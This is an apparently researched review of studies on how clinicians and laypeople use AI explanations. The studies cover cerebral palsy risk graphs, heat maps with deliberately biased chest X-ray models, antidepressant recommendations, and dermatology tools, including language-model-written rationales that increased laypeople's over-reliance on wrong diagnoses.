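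She couldn't quite do that, because the graph showed only when the predicted risk rose, and the clinicians themselves picked out the clenched fist as the explanation. The model might have responded to the fist, the foot, or something in the video unrelated to cerebral palsy. Babies often clench their fists, so a clinician who searches a suspicious clip for a reason will probably find one.

### The infant on whom they disagreed

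The clinicians' assessments broadly matched the model's predictions for infants 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Infant 8 was the main test, because the clinicians thought the risk was low but the model estimated it at 76%.

"My first thought is: what did I miss?" Hanne said. She studied the graph, watched the video again and formally assessed the movements of infant 8, who "did not do very well". The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy and kept their conclusion, but decided to watch the child more closely.

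This is very close to critical engagement as Lim and colleagues describe it. The clinicians made up their minds before they saw the prediction, looked for grounds for it, and changed their plan only as far as they thought the evidence justified. Besides accepting or rejecting the advice, they could keep their diagnosis and look again later, whereas a doctor treating a possible case of sepsis often can't wait.

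The graph's contribution is less clear. For infant 8, most of the windows were above the cut-off, so the graph gave the clinicians no particular clip to check. The 76% score alone might also have sent Hanne back to the video. Nobody showed clinicians the same infant with and without the graph. Measuring its effect would take a randomized comparison, like the one researchers have run on less prescriptive advice for sepsis.

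Sporsem and colleagues observed whether the clinicians trusted the predictions, but did not assess whether the predictions or the clinicians were correct. If infant 8 was healthy, the clinicians were right to resist the model, and the closer monitoring was a precaution that added little burden. If infant 8 was not healthy, they kept a wrong conclusion even after looking again. Because the clinicians saw the predictions only after deciding on treatment, the study can't show how they would have used the model when making that decision.

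The study covers nine infants and three clinicians in one clinic. Two of its authors were also informants, though they took no part in collecting or analysing the data. The hospital, the university and one of those two authors may profit if the system goes on sale. This doesn't make the observations unreliable, but they are better evidence of what an explanation can be used for than of how well it works.

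### More output, or an explanation

From a technical point of view, the graph is hardly an explanation, because it only replaces one prediction with a series of predictions. The team's software developer made a similar point, saying, "It is not XAI that has convinced our clinicians, it is just the output."

On the functional account, showing which parts of the video the model scored as risky counts as an explanation because a specialist can then judge those parts with her own expertise. The scores come from the model itself, so she doesn't have to trust a second algorithm.

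But the graph supports only some of the conclusions a clinician might want to draw. After watching the last 30 seconds of infant 3's video, Hanne could reasonably conclude that she saw nothing there to worry about. She would need a faithful account of what the model had responded to before concluding that the fist had misled it and that its prediction should therefore count for less.

The graph is also more useful for checking high scores than low ones. Hanne asked for an explanation of the model's output for infant 2 because she wanted to know why the score was low. A graph of that video would presumably have been low throughout, so it wouldn't have shown whether the signs that concerned her had influenced the score.

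Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding". Clinicians who can compare their judgement with the model's may come to believe that it reasons as they do, and then check its predictions less carefully. When its prediction differs from their judgement, they may assume that they have missed something instead of suspecting that the model is wrong. Hanne's first thought about infant 8 was that she had missed something, though she then considered the case further.

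### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as an example of evaluative AI, an idea from the computer scientist Tim Miller. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. One, Bluster, always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. The other, Prudence, asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

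Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster, because it makes a recommendation and then defends it. A clinician who disagrees gets little help in testing her own idea. Even an explanation of why the system chose A over B gives only the case for A. An evaluative system would offer evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to her.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and rules out the unlikely ones, leaving perhaps three. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a certain colour, is scarred and sometimes bleeds) and the evidence against it (it is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour). She can then do the same for melanoma. She is trying to work out what is causing the symptoms, rather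 than why the machine produced its diagnosis, as she would be with an ordinary explainable system.

The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that gives reasons for only one answer doesn't provide that evidence.

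Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that come up fairly rarely, when the person responsible has time to explore. It means more work for the user, and people tend to avoid mental effort. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before they saw the AI's answer somewhat reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least. Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

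The idea has some experimental support. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system that showed evidence for and against hypotheses. People made more accurate decisions with it, and relied on the AI less, than when they received a recommendation or only an explanation, but it slightly increased under-reliance compared with the recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a web application that applies this approach to medical images, showing positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. This makes Miller's example practical but doesn't show that doctors diagnose better with it.

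The cerebral palsy system only partly fits Miller's description of evaluative AI. As in evaluative AI, the clinicians decide what to investigate and can test the prediction against their own view. But the system still gives an overall risk score, and it offers no competing diagnoses or reasons against its own prediction.

Sporsem and colleagues turn this looser idea into a specification for developers. Their "evaluative requirements" state what evidence a system must show and what users must be able to do with it, so that users can form, test and revise hypotheses by comparing the system's outputs with their own assessment. The graph with its replayable video meets such a requirement. They argue that developers will discover these requirements by watching experts use early versions of a system, since experts often can't describe how they reach a judgement. They also warn hospitals hoping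 to save time with AI that the extra checking slows clinicians down.

### Why some radiologists check and others don't

Sporsem and colleagues see a parallel in an earlier study of radiology. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. In each department, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI tool's result. The result came without an explanation and usually differed from their opinion.

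| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool shows | Circles on a CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | An age, and whether it is normal |
| What radiologists are most unsure about | Whether they have found every nodule | Whether an abnormal area is malignant | Relatively little |
| What they do when the tool disagrees | Investigate | Look briefly, then usually dismiss it | Don't investigate |

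The lung radiologists zoomed in on each circle, scrolled through the surrounding tissue, changed the contrast and compared older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these "AI interrogation practices", the ways experts relate the tool's claims to their own. One doctor found three circles in places he hadn't marked. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

Like the graph in Norway, the circles showed where to look but not why. But the breast radiologists also received marks on an image and rarely investigated them, so showing experts where to look isn't enough to make them check.

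The radiologists needed to know different things. A circle can help someone who is afraid of having missed a nodule, but it helps much less when someone has already seen an abnormal area and is trying to decide whether it is cancer. A CT scan also gives a radiologist many more ways to examine a suspicious spot than a mammogram does. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," said one of the breast radiologists, who saw more than 100 patients a day and had less than three minutes for each.

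The clinicians in Norway were better placed to check because they could replay the video, had the skills to judge it, and could revisit their decision over months. Less experienced staff in a busier clinic might treat the same graph the way the breast radiologists treated their marks.

Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the doctors who investigated made better decisions, because they lacked long-term information about the patients. Ignoring the breast tool may sometimes have been sensible, since the tool marked a lot of harmless tissue. In one case, though, a radiologist called a woman back for more images because of an area that the tool hadn't marked. A colleague read the new images and judged the area benign. The woman might have avoided the extra test if the first radiologist had given more weight to the tool's result, although only her later health could confirm that the area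 was harmless.

### When clinicians open an explanation

Hanne had little interest in the model's assessment of infant 1 because she agreed with it. Clinicians elsewhere expect to behave similarly. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina about a prototype that would predict whether a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus. One said they might open the explanation if the system rated a patient high-risk and they thought the risk was lower, but probably wouldn't if they agreed with the rating. The senior intensive care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed also tended to focus on explanations when an output was unexpected or gave them new information.

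Some of the HIV staff also wanted explanations to help them decide what to do. One imagined a 67% risk broken down into shares for drug use, missed medication and homelessness, which might prompt a social worker to look for housing. That could be a good decision, since several staff knew from experience that homeless patients struggle to get their medication. But, as with lactate on the surgical ward, the share for homelessness wouldn't show how much housing would lower the patient's risk.

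The clinicians were responding to a mock-up with three sample patients, whose risk levels the researchers had set in advance. The explanations were raw output from an attribution method, and some staff may have found the variable names hard to read. The interviews therefore show when clinicians think they would want an explanation, which could differ from when they would want one in real use.

Clinicians may also face two explanations that conflict, like those Rahman and colleagues showed to intensive care staff. Each was a list of the top three reasons for an alert. For one patient, the first reason on one list matched the vital sign that later triggered the emergency alert, while nothing on the other list did. The staff mostly treated the lists as a prompt to examine the patient. One senior nurse said she would take the alert seriously even if the explanation wasn't very good, and work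 out for herself what was wrong.

That habit is safe when the alert is correct, as it always was in the exercise, but it is less helpful for judging the model. One doctor preferred the list that "fits with my ground truth". A clinician who chooses between explanations this way learns which one agrees with her, not which one is faithful to the model. The five-second graph can't produce this kind of conflict because it displays the model's own scores, but the clinicians who rewatched infant 3's video also looked for something that made sense to them.

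Clinicians save time by looking at explanations mainly when they disagree with the model, and an explanation is most likely to change a decision in those cases. But this practice has the weakness that Jongsma and Sand found in the rule of disagreement. If the clinicians and the model had both missed the same signs in infant 1, nobody would have had a reason to watch the video again.

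## Respiratory failure: whether heat maps expose a biased model

Nobody in the Norwegian clinic knew whether the model or the clinicians were right about infant 8. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan knew which predictions were unsound because they had deliberately biased some of the models. They tested whether a heat map would help clinicians notice the bias.

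The patients in the trial's vignettes had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have several of these at once, and each needs a different treatment.

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read about each patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of the three causes was. They judged two vignettes without AI, then six with an AI score from 0 to 100 for each cause. Three of these six used a biased model, and nobody told the clinicians which. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see the scores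 alone.

The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes three biased models. The first always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. The second always gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always gave a high COPD score when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw scores from only one biased model, and the scores for the other two causes came from standard models.

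Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

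The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the figures in the table are rounded), a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps might undo more than half of the loss or add to it. Clinicians who saw a biased model with heat maps still did clearly worse than they had with no AI.

MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that most of the loss was in specificity, the ability to rule out a disease that the patient doesn't have. That fits the design, since all three biases pushed scores up. The researchers showed a heat map only when a score was above 50, so the trial didn't test whether heat maps help when a model misses a disease.

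### Bright bones and a high pneumonia score

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two of the heat maps. In one, the patient has pneumonia, and the standard model's map highlights the left lung. In the other, the patient doesn't have pneumonia, and the map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The researchers had trained this second model to predict age, which it did from features such as bone density, and then presented its output as a pneumonia score.

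The second map correctly showed which regions affected the model's score. It couldn't show that the model was estimating age from them, but the clinician could disregard the score without knowing this. She only had to recognize that pneumonia is an infection of the lungs and that the score was based on bones, so it wasn't evidence of whether the patient had pneumonia.

Her reasoning could fail at several points. She might not notice where the bright areas are, especially if she goes straight to the score and barely glances at the picture.

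If she does notice, she still has to know that the region is irrelevant. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) describes an earlier model from the same group that focused on pacemakers when it predicted heart failure. A pacemaker isn't a sign of fluid in the lungs, but people who have one are more likely to have heart failure, so a bright spot outside the lungs can mark a reasonable clue. Old age is a real risk factor for pneumonia too. A clinician who guessed that the bones stood for age might have rightly thought that age was worth taking into account, but it didn't justify a high score for every patient over 80.

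She also has to recognize that the score is not evidence for or against pneumonia, and give it no weight. The score may still be correct, because an 84-year-old patient may well have pneumonia even if the model has no good grounds for predicting it.

Finally, the clinician has to return to her own judgement, which is difficult if she was already unsure and has seen a high score. The trial's registered outcomes are all diagnoses and treatment choices, so they show that clinicians failed to discount the biased scores, but not at which step their reasoning failed.

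### Taking the wrong score away

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment by the same group, tested a system that withholds predictions likely to mislead. When a score was wrong, the system removed it and displayed a message that the model "defers to you", so clinicians didn't have to inspect a heat map or work out that the score was unsound. The researchers could do this reliably because they knew the diagnoses, but a real system would have to guess which of its predictions were wrong.

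The 259 participants, from nine states, chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. For the conditions that the model got wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Wrong score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the score eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although every clinician had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have made the other conditions easier to think of. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, wasn't statistically significant.

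If an explanation exposed every unsound score, clinicians would be in a similar position, with one score to disregard and two to use. They might then decide differently than they would have without AI.

### Whether clinicians knew that models can be biased

The simplest explanation for the 2023 result is that clinicians didn't know what to look for. Someone who has never heard that a model can learn the wrong thing has little reason to see bones highlighted on a heat map as a warning. Lim and colleagues partly agree, concluding from the trial that clinicians need to know more about AI.

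The later experiment offers some support. Among the 78 participants who had used a decision support tool in practice, wrong scores lowered accuracy by 9 points, and withholding them restored all 9. Among the 181 who hadn't, accuracy fell by 12 points, and withholding the scores restored only 3. But Jabbour and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

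Warnings help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. In one experiment, university students followed fewer wrong suggestions if they had read that the system was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time. In another, a general warning helped somewhat, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked alone. People could do the task well without help, so ignorance about AI can't have been the only problem.

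Nobody in these experiments saw an explanation, so the results don't show whether a warned clinician would read a heat map better. To find out, researchers could repeat the Michigan trial and warn half of each group about biased models. If ignorance was the obstacle, warned clinicians with heat maps should reject more of the biased scores without rejecting more of the sound ones. If they reject more of both, the warning has only made them more suspicious of the model in general. *Do as AI say* suggests more specific preparation, in which clinicians work through a library of test cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses.

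### Whether the heat maps were good enough

Another possibility is that the heat maps themselves are at fault. In some early tests, researchers replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever it has learned, and found that some kinds of heat map hardly changed. *RoentMod* (2025) raises the concern that such maps may trace edges in the image rather than reflect the model's decision-making.

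The Michigan trial used Grad-CAM, which did pass this test in a recent study of chest X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, randomized parts of two models and found that the maps no longer resembled the originals. Grad-CAM was still imprecise. For 57.5% of findings, the brightest point on the better model's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Other radiologists marking the same findings hit that area 88.8% of the time. In a 2025 study of a muscle disease, *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, seven radiologists reviewed heat maps and complained of similar imprecision, describing the highlights as "very broad and generic". Five of them fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust.

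But imprecision doesn't explain the Michigan result very well. Jabbour told MDedge that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the disease. A clinician can see that the bright areas are over the spine and collarbones even without a sharp outline.

Real errors are seldom so easy to see. Chapagai and colleagues trained their models at one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the region of the heart and lungs. With the better model, fewer than 3% of flags had a map less concentrated on that region than an evenly coloured image would be, and the figures were similar for correct and incorrect flags. A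 doctor who had learned to distrust maps that highlight the wrong part of the image would rarely have seen such a map, even when the flag was wrong.

The study also tests whether explanations of wrong predictions look different from those of right ones, which London's side of the earlier dispute doubts. If a heat map's concentration carried no information about whether a flag was correct, it would be higher for a random correct flag than for a random false alarm half the time. At the training hospital, it was higher 48% of the time. The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the threshold, was higher for the correct flag 65% of the time.

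The heat maps did better in Vietnam, at 62%, but confidence did better still, at 69%. At the training hospital, a more concentrated map was slightly more likely to accompany an error after allowing for confidence, but in Vietnam it was more likely to accompany a correct flag. A rule of thumb learned at one hospital could therefore mislead a doctor at another.

Combining the heat maps with confidence didn't noticeably improve error detection at any site. This somewhat supports London's side of the dispute, though a single measure of concentration can't capture everything a radiologist might see in a map.

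Researchers have used heat maps to detect biased models. In the study described in *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, the heat maps were brightest outside the lungs, and the researchers concluded from this that the public X-ray collections used to train such models were biased. The Michigan clinicians had to make much the same inference while trying to diagnose a patient rather than audit a model. Bias is also a pattern across patients, which is hard to recognise from one map. *RoentMod* notes that experts must review large sets of heat maps to find such shortcuts, and *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends looking for systematic bias in explanations of the model's behaviour as a whole. Whoever tests the system before a hospital uses it should do this work.

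### Whether any explanation counts as support

Perhaps clinicians treat any explanation, whatever it shows, as a sign that the model has good reasons. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* says radiologists need training to read explanations critically "rather than as proof".

If so, biased scores should have done more harm with heat maps than without them. In the Michigan trial they did slightly less, although the confidence interval includes a small harmful effect from the maps. The result fits just as well with clinicians having mostly ignored the maps.

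An experiment on antidepressants separates the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose drugs for invented patients with depression. Each clinician made five choices without AI and 12 with an AI recommendation. A third of the recommendations were deliberately poor, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

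Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some with a placebo statement that they were "based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (standard diagnosis codes). Others listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed, or gave experts' prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia. Five specialists had rated every drug for every patient, and clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. Without AI, they averaged 0.357.

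| Explanation | Score after a good recommendation | Score after a poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the recommendation was poor, no explanation brought clinicians back to their unaided score. They did worst with the list of patient features, which most resembles the feature attributions that hospitals use. It was the only display that left them significantly below their unaided score, though it wasn't significantly worse than the others. Clinicians did no worse with the placebo than with no explanation, so the mere presence of an explanation doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature list may have been persuasive because it was simple and contained little information. After poor advice, clinicians had the highest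 average score with the rules, which gave them some pharmacology to check against the patient, but that difference may be due to chance.

The researchers had made up the recommendations, so there was no real model for the explanations to describe. The study therefore tested whether an explanation prompted clinicians to reconsider poor advice, not whether clinicians could detect a biased model. It also measured accuracy by agreement with five experts, in a field where several drugs are often reasonable.

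Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. Two-thirds of the recommendations were good, so rejecting nearly all of them was a poor strategy. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning were also slightly less accurate and more confident. These results complicate the idea that clinicians need to know more about AI.

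Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by keeping a wrong pneumonia score the same and changing only the heat map. Some clinicians would see no map, others a map highlighting the bones, and others a convincing but false map highlighting the lungs. If both maps made clinicians more likely to accept the score, they would be treating any explanation as support for it. If neither map made a difference, they would probably be ignoring the maps. If only the bone map made them less likely to accept the score, they would be reading the map as its designers intended. Asking clinicians afterwards which region was highlighted would show whether they had noticed it.

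### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A heat map is indirect evidence that a model is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors much more direct evidence, the outcomes of their own treatment decisions. In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups.

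| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high sensitivity" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

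In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the first group had received a drug that worked. To notice this, a doctor had to compare the two groups' recoveries among only the patients she had treated. She also left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so she had little chance to learn how they did without the drug.

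Doctors had no such excuse in the second experiment. About 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the doctor did. The average doctor left 19 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. Doctors still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and as more effective in the group where the AI had predicted it would be.

Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental or validated. Their training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A doctor who assumed the system had been tested on thousands of patients had some grounds for trusting it over 60 of her own. This justifies the doctors' treatment decisions better than their ratings of the drug. They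 knew the drug had not yet been proved to work, and they had just watched untreated patients recover as often as treated ones.

These experiments included no explanations, so they don't test whether one would have helped. But they suggest that doctors can go on relying on an AI system even when understanding the evidence against it requires no knowledge of how models work. In the first experiment, doctors who thought the system unreliable, or who disliked AI in general, were not significantly less influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat.

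## Skin cancer: explanations that inform specialists and explanations that persuade

The doctors in those experiments knew nothing about the invented disease, so they had little medical knowledge with which to judge the AI's labels. A dermatologist has years of practice telling melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, from ordinary moles, or nevi. If an AI system names the signs of melanoma it has found and marks where they are, she can look at the same spot and decide whether she agrees. Someone without her training may simply find the explanation convincing. Two research programmes on skin images, one with dermatologists and the other with primary care physicians and laypeople, appear to show this difference.

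### A system that names what dermatologists look for

Most explanations of skin cancer AI are pictures. A review, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found 26 papers on explainable tools for skin cancer, of which 17 used explanations based on images and 8 used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. A system from the German Cancer Research Center uses both. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes its current version. For each magnified image of a lesion, the system displays a diagnosis, a text naming a feature that supports the diagnosis, and the region where the feature appears. Dermatologists already use these features, such as an irregular network of pigment, which is on their checklists for melanoma.

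The system learned these features from images that dermatologists had annotated. On those images, training corrected errors in the network's diagnoses, the features it identified and the regions it attended to. A network trained only on annotated images didn't diagnose new images well enough, so the group added unannotated images, on which training corrected only the diagnosis.

The current version has a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi that it classifies correctly. On images from a clinic left out of the training data, this fell to 76.9%. An ordinary network without explanations scored 83.6% and 77.1%, so the explanations don't seem to have reduced accuracy.

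These changes may have made the explanations less faithful to how the network reaches its diagnosis. In the group's original design, the network first predicts the features and then bases the diagnosis on them. The current version has separate outputs for the two, and the diagnosis apparently no longer has to depend on the predicted features. If the dermatologist can see a feature that the display names, she has learned something about the lesion whether or not the diagnosis depended on that feature. But if she can't find it, she can't be sure that the diagnosis depended on it.

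The group tested an earlier version in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). Adding explanations to the AI's predictions made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. Their accuracy rose only slightly, and the rise wasn't statistically significant, so it remained unclear whether the explanations improved diagnosis.

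In the 2025 study, participants only had to diagnose each lesion and no longer rated their confidence and trust. The group also used a more accurate classifier than the earlier one, which had scored 81%. The new classifier showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier one had shown every feature it predicted, including doubtful ones.

### Less than half an image per dermatologist

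In the 2025 study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas and half nevi. They saw the images first with only the system's diagnoses, and then with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. It rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

With 16 images, each one counts for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Even with explanations, the average dermatologist scored below the 86.5% that the classifier alone reached on the larger set the images came from. The gain was unrelated to years of experience. In the 2024 study, by contrast, dermatologists who more often used dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) benefited more.

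Everyone saw the explanations second, so the gain could have come from practice, as in the studies of neurosurgeons and insulin doses. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first phase may have affected the second, but they cite research in which physicians were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. That research used radiology images, though, and people can get better with practice without remembering any particular image.

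Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first, or adding a control group that saw the plain diagnoses twice, would have helped separate the two effects. Without either, nobody can tell how much of the half-image gain came from the explanations.

The study also tracked where the dermatologists looked, using a webcam for 51 of them and a more precise device for 25. It counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

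| Average fixations per image | Dermatologist agreed with the system | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Fixations averaged about 0.3 seconds, so dermatologists spent nearly two seconds longer looking at an image when they disagreed with the system, while the explanation added a second at most. This is objective evidence that clinicians look harder when the output conflicts with their own view, as those in Norway and South Carolina did or said they would.

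Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, but this isn't evidence that the explanations made them look more critically. Disagreement added about as many fixations without an explanation (5.4) as with one (6.0), and the extra fixations in the second phase may only mean that there was more on the screen. Difficult images could also have made dermatologists both disagree more and look longer. Because the study didn't record first answers, it counts dermatologists who initially disagreed but were persuaded to abandon a correct diagnosis as having agreed, and those cases matter most for over-reliance.

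### Prose that persuades laypeople

The study behind Columbia DBMI's article on misinformed patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments. In one, 623 laypeople each classified the lesions in 12 photographs as melanoma or nevus. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

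In the other, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. This was hardly a test of skin cancer diagnosis, since only one of the four main conditions, a rare lymphoma of the skin, is a cancer. The others were eczema, Lyme disease and a rash called pityriasis rosea.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's diagnosis with either its confidence, a heat map, three similar images or a written explanation. To produce the written explanations, the researchers gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, and asked it for the reasons behind the diagnosis. GPT-4V didn't make the diagnosis and had no access to the workings of the model that did. It was therefore like Lim and colleagues' rhetorician, who defends whatever decision he is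 given.

The table shows how far laypeople's accuracy moved from their unaided level, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the best results overall but the worst when the AI was wrong. Compared with the basic display, it added 4.8 points to the gain from right advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. Neither effect was significant on its own, but the gap between results with right and wrong advice was significantly wider with the written explanation. If those figures held at other error rates, the written explanation would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, even though it made people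 more likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

In this experiment, AI support mostly helped laypeople recognise harmless moles. Their accuracy rose by 11 points on nevi but barely changed on melanomas, which people who use such a tool at home are presumably most afraid of missing.

The written explanations rarely mentioned signs that weren't there. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included the phrase "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetric too. A layperson can see that the mole is lopsided without knowing how much that matters. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor helped laypeople more than poorly rated heat maps or matches did, which suggests that laypeople weren't judging the quality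 of the reasons.

In the preprint, laypeople's confidence rose by an average of 1.9 points with either the written explanation or the basic display. But when the AI was wrong, the written explanation weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. The news reports *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) and *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) say that the written explanations raised people's confidence in wrong answers, which is a broader claim than the preprint supports.

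### Whether the physicians caught the errors

According to Zewe, clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance" and did best with only the prediction. The second claim rests on a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the basic display it refers to also showed the model's confidence. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The basic display raised this by 25.8 percentage points, the heat map by 21.6, the similar images by 21.0 and the written explanation by 17.7. The 95% confidence interval for the written explanation compared with the basic display runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. DHInsights does mention that the difference wasn't significant.

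The claim about errors has a different problem. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, but they were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score. Laypeople started at about 70%, so they had more right answers to lose, and each one they gave up for the AI's wrong answer lowered their accuracy.

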